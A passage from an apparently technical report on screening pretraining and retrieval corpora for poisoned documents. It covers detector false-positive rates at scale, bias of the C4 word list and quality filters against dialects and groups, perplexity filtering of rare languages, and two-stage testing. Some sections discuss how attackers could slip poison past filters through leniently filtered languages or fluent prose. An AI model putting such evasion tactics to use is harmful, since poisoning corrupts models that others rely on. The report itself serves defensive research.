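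Clean documents can also agree with each other, especially when the answer is well known. On 17 questions for which at least three of the retrieved documents supported the correct answer, the three models raised false alerts 39.2% of the time. Correct information that many sources repeat is thus more likely to set off the detector than information found in only one place. A pretraining filter that worked this way would be especially likely to remove widely reported facts and standard explanations, though the loss would matter less because other documents repeat the same information.

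If one question in 1,000 were under attack, only about 1 in 150 alerts in the balanced setting would be real. The researchers list this base-rate effect as a limitation, so they recommend using TRACE as a first screening step whose alerts need further checks, and advise against using it to block documents automatically.

### The reported rates in a billion documents

The table applies the reported rates to a billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned. The rows for RAGuard, RAGDefender, DRS and the scorer use the general-knowledge collection from *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The rows for TRACE treat each document as if it were a set of retrieved documents, which is a rough approximation.

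| Detector and test | Type of data | False-positive rate | Recall | Clean documents flagged | Clean documents flagged per poisoned one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, 5% poison assumed | Images | 7.5% (quota) | – | 75 million | – |
| TraceGuard, average of 19 attacks | Image-text | 5.4% | 98.4% | 54 million | 55,000 |
| TraceGuard, clean mixture | Image-text | 20% | – | 200 million | – |
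| RAGuard, original benchmark | Retrieval | 6.5% | 80.9% | 65 million | 80,000 |
| RAGuard, overlap removed | Retrieval | 6.1% | 23.7% | 61 million | 260,000 |
| RAGDefender, original benchmark | Retrieval | 2.5% | 95.5% | 25 million | 26,000 |
| DRS, original benchmark | Retrieval | 15.4% | 14.6% | 154 million | 1.1 million |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer, original benchmark | Retrieval | 1.0% | 98.5% | 10 million | 10,000 |
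| TRACE, balanced setting | Retrieval | 13.2% | 88.1% | 132 million | 150,000 |
| TRACE, stricter setting | Retrieval | 7.7% | – | 77 million | – |
| Needed for 50% precision | Pretraining text | 0.00009% | 90% | 900 | 1 |

The scorer's likelihood ratio of about 98 is the highest in the table apart from the last row, but only about one in 10,000 of its flags would be correct. DRS has a likelihood ratio slightly below 1 on this collection, so a flag from it is no evidence of poison.

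For a developer willing to delete flagged documents unread, recall matters more than precision, and the recall figures in the table are doubtful. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence when a detector scores each document on its own. But spectral signatures and TraceGuard compare the examples in a dataset with each other, and poison thousands of times rarer than in the tests gives them a much weaker pattern to find. Their recall at 1 ppm could be close to zero even if the poisoned documents were exactly like those in the tests.

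Testing this directly would take much larger datasets. The largest dataset used to time TraceGuard had about 592,000 examples, so a single poisoned example would have been 1.7 ppm. The largest collection that Kumar and Sahaym used had 33,530 documents, so one poisoned document would have been about 30 ppm. A test with 250 poisoned documents at 1 ppm would need a corpus of 250 million documents.

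## Word lists, quality classifiers and dialects: the C4 corpus

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% rarely flags 1% of every kind of document. Like TraceGuard on its mixture of image sources, the filters that developers use on web text remove far more of some kinds of document than of others, and several studies have measured whose text they remove. These filters are designed to remove offensive or low-quality text, not poison, but some use criteria that a poison detector might also use.

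### How an average hides a group

Suppose that clean documents fall into several groups. Group *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all clean documents, and the detector flags a share *fᵢ* of that group. The overall false-positive rate is the weighted average:

*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

None of the terms can be negative, so no group's rate can exceed *f* ÷ *wᵢ*. If the overall rate is 1%, a group that makes up 10% of the corpus can lose at most 10% of its documents. A group that makes up 0.1% can lose all of its documents, which would account for only a tenth of the overall rate. A low overall rate therefore limits the share of documents that a large group can lose, but sets no such limit for a group whose share of the corpus is smaller than the rate.

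### C4's word list

The best-known case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google built from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used to train its T5 model. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what one of C4's filters had removed. The filter deleted every document that contained a word on a public list of "bad" words, regardless of context. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

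The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%. But it removed 21% of the tokens, because the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest. This kind of rule is more likely to delete longer documents because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

To see which varieties of English the list removed, Dodge and colleagues used an existing model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety, and they gave each document its most likely label. They did not try to identify the writers.

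The removal rates below are theirs. The other columns follow from those rates and the make-up of the finished corpus.

| Label | Share of documents before the list | Removed by the list | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 97.7% | 6.2% | 6.06 points |
| Other | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.15 points |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 0.12% | 32% | 0.04 points |
| African American English | 0.11% | 42% | 0.05 points |
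| All | 100% | 6.3% | 6.3 points |

If the list had removed the two smallest groups at the same rate as White-aligned English, the overall rate would have fallen only from 6.29% to 6.22%. A developer watching the total would not have noticed the difference. (The 6.3% doesn't match the 7.6% from the document counts, and rounding can't explain the gap, so the group rates are probably less exact than they look.)

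The list was meant to remove sexual and offensive text, and some of the removals were correct. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

They also checked 22 kinds of identity mention and found that words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", were the most strongly associated with removal. In a random sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The list was therefore arguably meant to catch most of the sampled documents. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless documents with these words that the list kept, but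 the sample included only removed documents.

The dialect labels are also less reliable than the table suggests. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same dialect model to C4 and got slightly different counts, which imply that the list removed 37% of the documents labelled African American English. They also asked three native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, and in only 23.0% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The dialect is rare, so mislabelled text easily outnumbers it, which is the same problem that language classifiers have on a web crawl.

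The 42% is therefore the loss for text that looks like African American English to a model trained on tweets. The loss for people who write in the dialect could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the word list removed writing in the dialect itself. They used another model to look for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that the word list had made all of them less common in the documents labelled as the dialect.

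### What a quality classifier prefers

Developers later relied more on classifiers that score a document's overall quality. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier used for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) from its published description. The classifier is trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl text, and the rebuilt version did so with 91.7% accuracy.

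The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this purpose because they are all the same kind of publication, and the school's location can be linked to census data. A regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, gave the following differences in the average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

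- Schools in entirely rural counties scored 6.9 points lower than those in entirely urban ones.
- A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a college degree added 1 point.
- Doubling local home values added 1 point.
- Quadrupling the number of students added about 1 point.

By these estimates, an urban school in an area with 60% college graduates would score about 11 points higher than a rural school in an area with 20% college graduates and homes worth a quarter as much. The direction is clear, but the model explains only 14% of the variation between schools. It also estimates only average scores. The number of articles a school would lose depends on how a developer uses the scores. GPT-3's developers used them to set each document's chance of selection.

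Subject matter affected scores more than location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

The score had little relation to other measures of quality. News outlets with good and bad records for accuracy got similar scores. For 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially well, while essays on travelling in a group tended to describe personal experiences and score low. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

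### Whose websites disappear

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested more filters on a wider range of authors. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted details about the owners from those pages, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Using self-descriptions avoids guessing a person's background from their dialect, though it leaves out people who don't describe themselves online.

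For most filters, the researchers removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores and, separately, looked at which pages were in the top 10%. This makes the results a direct test of the decomposition, because the overall removal rate is fixed and only the distribution can vary. Four classifiers differed only in their reference text, meaning the text they learned to treat as good:

| Reference text | Role most often removed | Share removed | Role most often in the top 10% | Share in the top 10% |
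|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Home inspector | 33% | Correspondent | 38% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspector | 31% | Game developer | 43% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilter | 25% | Correspondent | 32% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planner | 21% | Laureate | 35% |

These are the extremes among 780 roles, but each role had at least 1,000 websites, so chance can't account for differences this large. Classifiers also gave slightly lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations.

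Every filter kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. Simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, partly because organisations publish more product lists. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

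Location mattered more for the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with northern Europe, although every page had already passed another English test. Some of the lower-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the software mistook for foreign text. Pages associated with Asia still scored lowest on these filters after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

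### Newer filters and audits

These three studies describe older practice. C4 dates from 2019, GPT-3's classifier from 2020, and the filters in *AboutMe* from models released up to 2023. The removal of documents from C4 still affects later corpora to some extent, because they included C4 as one of their sources.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web documents labelled African American English and White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English documents worse average scores. The comparison has two weaknesses. The mainstream documents were about 50% longer, and many quality filters give longer documents higher scores. Average scores also don't show how many documents fall below a threshold. But the share of documents labelled African American English also differed between final corpora. It was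 0.12% in Dolma, an earlier version of the Allen Institute's corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that different kinds of filter can have opposite biases. They identified people named in samples of a 2024 Common Crawl release and measured how many of those mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities such as African Americans.

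| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers did the opposite. Part of the first difference arose because the filters worked as intended, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The quality classifiers could not replace a toxicity filter, because the one based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

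A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, reports that filters over-flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. C4's word list, for example, flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. However, the sample contained only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so these percentages are shares of flagged sentences, not of all mentions on the web. If the four filters together flagged 10% of all transgender mentions and 20% of all cisgender mentions, the word list would have flagged about 7.7% and 9.7% respectively, the reverse of the reported pattern. The study doesn't give the rates needed to rule this out.

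Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences from the study and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That would put the filters' precision at about 12%, but the researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so precision on typical flagged content may be higher.

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, suggests that quality filters are a more likely cause of losses than toxicity classifiers. Slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores were harder for a model trained on Dolma to predict, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, since informal text might score low on quality and be hard to predict even if the filter had removed none of it.

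*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, applies a quality classifier to its web pages with an "extremely low threshold", so that it removes only very noisy text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch-first dataset, mostly avoids Common Crawl and uses curated sources to reduce bias and offensive content. This makes a filter less necessary, but the corpus still excludes people who aren't represented in those sources. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests for regional and cultural bias, among other things. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 recent model reports, most describe their filters too vaguely for outsiders to repeat this kind of check.

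### Distance from the reference text

Quality classifiers of the GPT-3 type all work in much the same way:

1. The developer collects reference text and a random sample of web text.
2. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the reference text and negative if it is more typical of the web sample.
3. The weights of the words in a new document add up to its score.

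The classifier's training labels record only each document's source, not its accuracy or writing quality, so any difference between the two sources can affect the score. Encyclopaedias and newspapers rarely use the first person or cover damp basements, which is enough to lower the scores of personal essays and home inspectors' websites.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality filtering works by removing bad data and that the text it keeps does not closely resemble the reference set. The study also found that one classifier had a bias related to document length. Removing long documents from the reference set did not fix this, but choosing web examples of similar length did, so the web sample can be as much a cause of bias as the reference text.

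The method of measuring distance also matters. Lucy and colleagues compared a Wikipedia classifier with a perplexity filter based on a small language model trained on Wikipedia. The two methods' rankings of 50 subjects had a correlation of only 0.38, even though both used Wikipedia as the standard.

### Would a poison detector do the same?

Several poison detectors, including RAGuard and DRS, also treat text that is far from a reference as suspicious. If a group's clean text is further from the reference than most clean text, these detectors will flag it more often.

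To estimate how much more often a filter flags documents from a small group than ordinary clean documents, suppose that the ordinary documents' scores follow a bell curve and the group's scores follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation.

| False-positive rate for most documents | Rate for the shifted group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 4 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 |
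| 1 in a million | 87 in a million | 87 |

A stricter threshold makes the treatment of the two groups more unequal but the loss much smaller. Before word-list filtering, C4 had about 440,000 documents labelled African American English. If they were the shifted group, the detector would remove about 41,000 of them at the 1% threshold and about 38 at the strictest one. A detector precise enough that about half of its flags are correct at 1 ppm would therefore do hardly any harm to such a group. The risk arises if a developer runs today's less precise detectors at 1% or 5% and deletes the flagged documents without reading them.

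A detector cannot use rarity to distinguish poisoned documents from documents in African American English. Documents labelled as that dialect made up about 0.11% of C4 before filtering, close to the 0.1% of tokens that Zhang and colleagues poisoned in 2024. At 1 ppm, poisoned documents would be about a thousand times rarer than the dialect documents, and C4 would contain about 400 of them. A poison detector that removed the same share of the dialect documents as the word list did would delete more than 400 dialect documents for every poisoned document in the corpus.

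A poison detector may also not disadvantage the same groups. It isn't designed to penalise swear words or cheap housing, and one that looks for repeated patterns may flag product pages or widely copied text instead. Quality classifiers and toxicity filters differ in whether they remove more mentions of men or of women, so it is hard to predict from either which way a poison detector would be biased. The studies of poison detectors covered so far break down errors by dataset or subject, not by who wrote the text. TraceGuard's losses on mixed data show that a poison detector can be very uneven across groups, but the groups in that test were image collections.

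If the detector is a classifier trained on examples of poisoned and clean text, the developer can reduce the problem by including more clean text from groups whose writing it might misjudge. Random sampling won't provide enough, because a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the corpus would contribute only about 100 of 100,000 clean training documents. A classifier could get all of them wrong with little effect on its overall error.

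Testing for uneven losses takes only about a thousand clean documents per group, but these are hard to find. Most of the documents that the dialect model labelled African American English with high confidence were not in the dialect, so a test on them would mainly measure how the detector handles search terms and rappers' names. Deas and colleagues also used transcripts of real conversations, which avoid this problem. However, 11 of their 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than both song lyrics and tweets, so a detector that passes a test on transcripts could still remove much of what people in the same community write online.

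## Perplexity filters on rare languages, technical text and unusual formatting

Corpus builders have used perplexity filters for years to remove junk from web text. The filters are also an obvious first defence against poison that contains random text, which language models predict very badly. But language models also predict plenty of harmless text badly, including rare languages, tables and log files.

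### How the score works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a document of *n* tokens, where *Pᵢ* is the probability given to token *i*:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *P*₁ + ln *P*₂ + … + ln *Pₙ*) ÷ *n*]

If every token in a document had a probability of 1 in 30, the document's perplexity would be 30. Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of token probabilities, so a stretch of very improbable text can raise the score of a whole document. If half of the tokens on a page have a perplexity of 30 and the other half 3,000, the page has a perplexity of 300.

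Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. *SynthCoder* (2025), a method for training code-completion models, filters the training data separately for each model family because the same sample can score differently under each.

### CCNet and later filters

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, describe an early large-scale version, built at Facebook AI:

1. Train a small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. Each model predicts a token from only the four before it, which makes it fast enough for billions of pages.
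2. Use the model for a page's language to calculate the page's perplexity.
3. Sort the pages in each language by score and divide them into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail.

The head contained journalism and other well-written text. To test the ranking, the team trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) on each part. On a test of analogies, embeddings trained on the English head scored 77.9, and those trained on the tail scored 62.0. The Polish scores were closer, at 65.3 and 59.9.

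Wenzek and colleagues decided not to use perplexity scores to delete pages. Some valid text, including chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, had ended up in the high-perplexity tail because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's.

Other developers delete documents by perplexity score. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tested versions of C4 that kept only the lowest-perplexity half or quarter of the text. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) discards every document above a chosen perplexity, mainly to remove badly extracted or encoded pages.

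Not all current multilingual pipelines use perplexity. *FineWeb2* instead applies rules about features such as word length, repetition and punctuation, and adjusts many of the thresholds to each language. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a pipeline that filters by a rule-based quality score, document length and confidence in the language label.

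### Why random text stands out

If someone picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can predict them better than by guessing, so their perplexity will be around 50,000 or higher. Ordinary prose often has a perplexity in the tens under a modern model. If half of a document is random tokens and the other half is prose with a perplexity of 30, the whole document will have a perplexity of at least about 1,200, which is about 40 times that of the prose alone.

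A filter could therefore have high recall against the gibberish attack, but its precision depends on how many clean documents score just as high.

### Clean text with high scores

A model predicts a language badly if its training data contained little of it. Wenzek and colleagues trained their English model on about 45 times as much text as their Gujarati one. The spread of scores differed greatly between languages, which they attributed to the size of each language's Wikipedia rather than the quality of the web pages. Their crawl contained 174 languages, and 126 of them had no model. Text that mixes languages also scores badly, because a model trained on one language assigns low probability to most words of the other.

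Technical text can score high in any language. Chemical formulas, mathematical notation and log files contain strings that rarely occur in encyclopaedia articles. Encoded data, such as an image stored as text, can look almost random. Each number in a table is hard to predict from the ones before it, and a badly scanned page is full of misspelt fragments. Verse may also score high because of its unusual word order or old spellings.

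Estimates of how much rare-language, technical or unusually formatted text a perplexity filter would remove rest mostly on inference. *CCNet* doesn't break down its scores by type of text, and many removal figures from other projects are percentages that the developers chose in advance. For example, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, filtered synthetic text in ten Indian languages. By default, they set each language's limit at the 80th percentile of scores on validation text, so 20% of that text would automatically fail. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 languages, reports how many documents its cleaning removed, but not how many were removed because of perplexity.

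| Source | Text | Rule | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | Keep the best-scoring half or quarter | 50% or 75%, chosen in advance |
| *SynthCoder* | Code | Remove the highest 5% and lowest 5% | 10%, chosen in advance |
| Manoj and colleagues | Validation text | Default perplexity limit | 20%, chosen in advance |
| Manoj and colleagues | Synthetic maths and reasoning | All filters together | 4.8% |
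| Manoj and colleagues | Other synthetic text | All filters together | 1.5% to 4.1% |
| *DCAD-2000* | Kyrgyz | All cleaning together | 6.8% |
| *DCAD-2000* | Luxembourgish | All cleaning together | 12.4% |

The filters removed a larger share of the synthetic maths and reasoning text than of any other kind. This fits the idea that notation has high perplexity, although other filters may have caused the difference. All the filters together removed less than 5% of any kind of synthetic text, whereas the default perplexity limit alone would remove 20% of the validation text. Some languages may have had looser limits, but text written by a language model is probably also more predictable than text written by people. If so, a perplexity filter would remove a smaller share of machine-written documents than of human ones.

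Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used the CCNet models to filter scanned documents but set thresholds by hand for each collection (*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*). In some French collections, they kept only passages with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. A fixed range like this removes the worst scanning errors, but it may also remove accurately scanned text in old or specialised language.

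Some developers remove tables deliberately. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which presents Turkish models for legal text, excludes web pages that consist mainly of tables or image links. *Glot500* (2023), a project covering about 500 languages, gives tabular data as an example of content without meaning. *Polish ModernBERT* drops sentences longer than 100 characters if less than 40% of the characters are letters, which would remove many formulas and rows of figures. These developers would hardly object if a poison filter removed the same text, but a developer who wants a model to know the melting points of rare compounds might, because that information may exist only in tables.

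### A language with 100,000 documents

Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents includes 100,000 in one small language. A perplexity filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the whole corpus but 40% of the documents in this language. (The calculation treats all of the documents as clean, which makes almost no difference at 1 ppm.)

| | Documents | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
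| The small language | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| Everything else | 999.9 million | 960,000 | 0.096% |
| Whole corpus | 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% |

The language makes up 0.01% of the corpus but 4% of the false positives. The filter wrongly removes 40,000 of its documents, but would remove only about 96 at the rate for the rest of the corpus. Yet those 40,000 add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. Twenty-five languages of this size, treated the same way, would produce a million false positives, as many as the filter produces in the whole corpus.

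The 40% is an assumption. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, it requires the average document in the language to score about 2.8 standard deviations higher than the average document elsewhere. That difference is easy to believe for a language the scoring model has hardly seen.

*FineWeb2* provides some indirect evidence from other kinds of filtering rule. It tested thresholds designed for English on nine other languages. The thresholds were unusable for two of the three groups of rules because, in at least one language, a single rule removed either more than 75% of the data or none of it.

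The 60,000 remaining documents would also be a biased sample of the language. The filter would remove informal writing first and keep the documents that the model predicts best, which are probably formal text similar to its training data.

If 1,000 poisoned documents were spread evenly over the corpus, the small language would contain 0.1 of them on average. The filter would therefore delete 40,000 clean documents for at most a one-in-ten chance of removing a poisoned one. This calculation would change considerably if an attacker concentrated the poisoned documents in one language.

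### Separate thresholds

The natural remedy is a separate threshold for each language or type of text. If the threshold for the small language flagged 0.1% of its clean documents, the filter would remove about 100 of them. Each threshold can be set from either the web pages themselves or text known to be good.

*CCNet* ranks web pages within each language, so a developer who deletes the worst third removes a third of the pages in every language, however many are junk. This deletes mostly good pages from a language where 5% are junk, and leaves a lot of junk in one where 60% are.

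Setting a threshold on good text, as Manoj and colleagues do, fixes the false-positive rate for that text, but web pages can be very different. For one group of rules, *FineWeb2* set each adjustable threshold to exclude 10% of the Wikipedia text in the language. Two rules had such thresholds, so together they could exclude at most 20% of Wikipedia, but the whole group removed 40% of the web text on average. The 40% isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the removed text was junk and a fixed rule also contributed. Still, the percentage of Wikipedia text removed was a poor guide to the percentage of web text removed.

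Thresholds set by a formula can also be wrong. *FineWeb2* sets the minimum confidence for each language label based on the spread of confidence scores in that language. The team trained models on data filtered at different thresholds and found that the formula's threshold was in the best range for seven of the nine test languages. For Hindi, the formula would have removed just over 20% of the documents, although the best results came from removing 5% to 10%.

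### When there is too little clean text

A small language may not have enough clean text to set a perplexity threshold properly. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean documents, none of which the filter flags. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 474 have more than 1,000 documents and only 203 have at least 10,000. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A threshold based on Bible verses could be far too strict for forum posts.

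The developer also has to set the threshold using text that the scoring model wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the model will assign that text unusually low perplexity, and the threshold will be too low. Splitting an already small collection makes both the model and the threshold less reliable.

The text used to train a perplexity model may not even be in the right language. *FineWeb2* compiled a list of common words in Dagbani, a language of Ghana, from the Dagbani Wikipedia. Many of the words were English, because that Wikipedia contains untranslated articles copied from the English one. A filter based on this list removed very little of the two terabytes of web text labelled Dagbani, most of which was English or German. With a list from a cleaned-up Wikipedia, the filter removed more than 99%. A perplexity model trained on the original articles would probably also have treated English as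 normal Dagbani.

Checking web text by hand takes a lot of reading when most of the pages are labelled with the wrong language. For *FineWeb2*, native speakers judged 2,000 documents labelled Moroccan Arabic and found that only about 35 (1.75%) were in the language. At that rate, they would have to read about 57,000 documents to find 1,000 in Moroccan Arabic.

These obstacles make it hard to prove a very low rate, but a small language mainly needs protection from a very high one. Twenty clean documents are enough to reveal the problem in the example, because a filter with a 40% false-positive rate would flag about eight of them, while one with a 1% rate would probably flag none. Three hundred clean documents with no errors would show that the rate is probably below 1%, which for a language of 100,000 documents means losing fewer than 1,000. That is still ten times the loss at 0.1%, but far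 less than the 40,000 lost at 40%. The sample has to include the kinds of writing the developer wants to keep, because 300 Bible chapters would reveal little about how the filter treats forum posts.

If even this is impossible, the developer can exempt the group from the filter. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues did something similar when they removed English lines from the other languages in CommonLID. The software mistook too many lines in five languages, including Irish and Shona, for English, so they exempted those languages. They also checked a sample of about 100 lines in each language by hand.

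### Whether lenient thresholds help attackers

An attacker who learns that a filter is looser for one language, or that the developer exempts tables or log files, could put all the poison in those documents. The attacker may not need to write in the language, because language classifiers mislabel a lot of junk as rare languages and might do the same with random text.

But concentrating the poison also makes it easier to find. Suppose 250 of the 100,000 documents in the small language are poisoned, a prevalence of 2,500 ppm. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 1,000 clean ones. Its precision would be 18%, compared with 0.009% in the billion-document example.

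The number of flags could also reveal an attack. Without one, the detector would flag about 1,000 documents in the language, and this number would usually vary by about 30 by chance, so an extra 225 flags would be easy to notice. This assumes that the developer knows the language's normal rate, perhaps from earlier crawls, that clean documents don't arrive in large batches of near-copies, and that the detector still has 90% recall at the lenient threshold. A developer who has exempted the language completely has no flags to count, so it would be better to keep scoring the documents and recording the results even when the filter deletes none of them.

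A better scoring model could reduce the need for leniency. Gujarati text has high perplexity under an English model but not under a good Gujarati one, whereas random text has high perplexity under both. A developer could therefore flag only documents that score badly under every available model. *Glot500* trained a small character-based model for each language and used the scores to find collections that might be mislabelled. Such simple models take little compute to run, but a language with very little text will still have a poor one, and encoded data will have high perplexity under all of them.

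It is also unclear how useful poisoned documents in a small language would be to an attacker who wants to affect users of a widely spoken one. The gibberish experiments mixed the poison into largely English text, so they don't show whether 250 documents in a small language would change what a model does in English.

### Poison in ordinary prose

Fluent poisoned text can pass even a fairly strict perplexity threshold. In tests of poison for retrieval systems, *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports an average perplexity of 32.4 for fluent poisoned passages and 28.4 for clean ones, with a 95th percentile of 48.6 for the clean passages. The averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation, which is far too little for a useful likelihood ratio. A threshold low enough to catch most of the poisoned passages would also remove a large share of ordinary prose.

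Pretraining poison need not contain gibberish. The language-switching poison that Souly and colleagues tested used English and German, both predictable to a model that knows them. An English-only model would probably give the German text a high perplexity, but it would do the same to harmless bilingual pages, which are likely much more common than poisoned ones.

A perplexity filter therefore helps mainly against attacks that use random or garbled text. That may justify running one with a threshold so high that hardly any real writing in any language exceeds it. A lower threshold would remove more harmless text in rare languages and technical formats without adding much protection against poison written as ordinary prose.

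## A second test on flagged items: newborn screening and a pretraining filter

A developer can screen the whole corpus with a test that uses little compute, then run a slower or more compute-intensive test on only the flagged documents. The first test can be imprecise if the second clears most of the clean documents that the first flagged. How many the second test clears depends mainly on whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

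### How two tests combine

Suppose that each test has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that the developer removes a document only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

recall = 95% × 95% ≈ 90%

false-positive rate = 0.1% × 0.1% = 1 in a million

In a corpus of a billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, the first test flags 950 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. About 950 of every million flagged documents are poisoned, compared with 1 in every million in the corpus. After the second test, about 900 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones are still flagged, so precision is about 47%.

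The result is much worse if the second test repeats many of the first one's mistakes. In general:

combined false-positive rate = first test's rate × share of its false positives that the second test repeats

| False positives repeated | Clean documents left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.2% |
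| All | 1 million | 0.09% |

When the second test repeats 10% of the first test's mistakes, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, yet this leaves 100 times as many false positives as independent errors would. Keeping false positives within twice the independent number would require a correlation below about 0.001.

Overlapping misses are harmless by comparison. If two tests each miss 5% of poisoned documents, their combined recall is 95% when they miss the same documents and 90% when their misses don't overlap.

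Real text classifiers can share a large part of their mistakes. When Fedorova and colleagues required two language classifiers to agree, the average false-positive rate was 0.15%, compared with 0.25% for the better classifier alone. Independent errors would have given roughly 0.0009%. The comparison is rough because the rates are averages over several languages, and the test set consisted of languages that are easy to confuse. Still, the weaker classifier apparently repeated more than half of the better one's mistakes. A perplexity filter and an outlier detector might also share mistakes, since both measure how unusual a text is.

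A developer doesn't need labelled poison to check whether the two tests make the same mistakes. Nearly all of the million documents that the first test flags are clean, so the share that the second test also flags is close to the rate at which it repeats the first test's mistakes. If the tests were independent, both would flag about 1,900 documents. If both flag 100,000, either the tests have many mistakes in common or the corpus contains far more poison than the developer assumed.

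### Second tests in newborn screening

Many countries test a few drops of dried blood from nearly every newborn for dozens of rare inherited disorders. The review *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism* reports 99.1% recall and 12.8% precision for the standard first test. False positives frighten families and can lead to unnecessary treatment, so laboratories often run a different assay on the same blood spot before contacting anyone.

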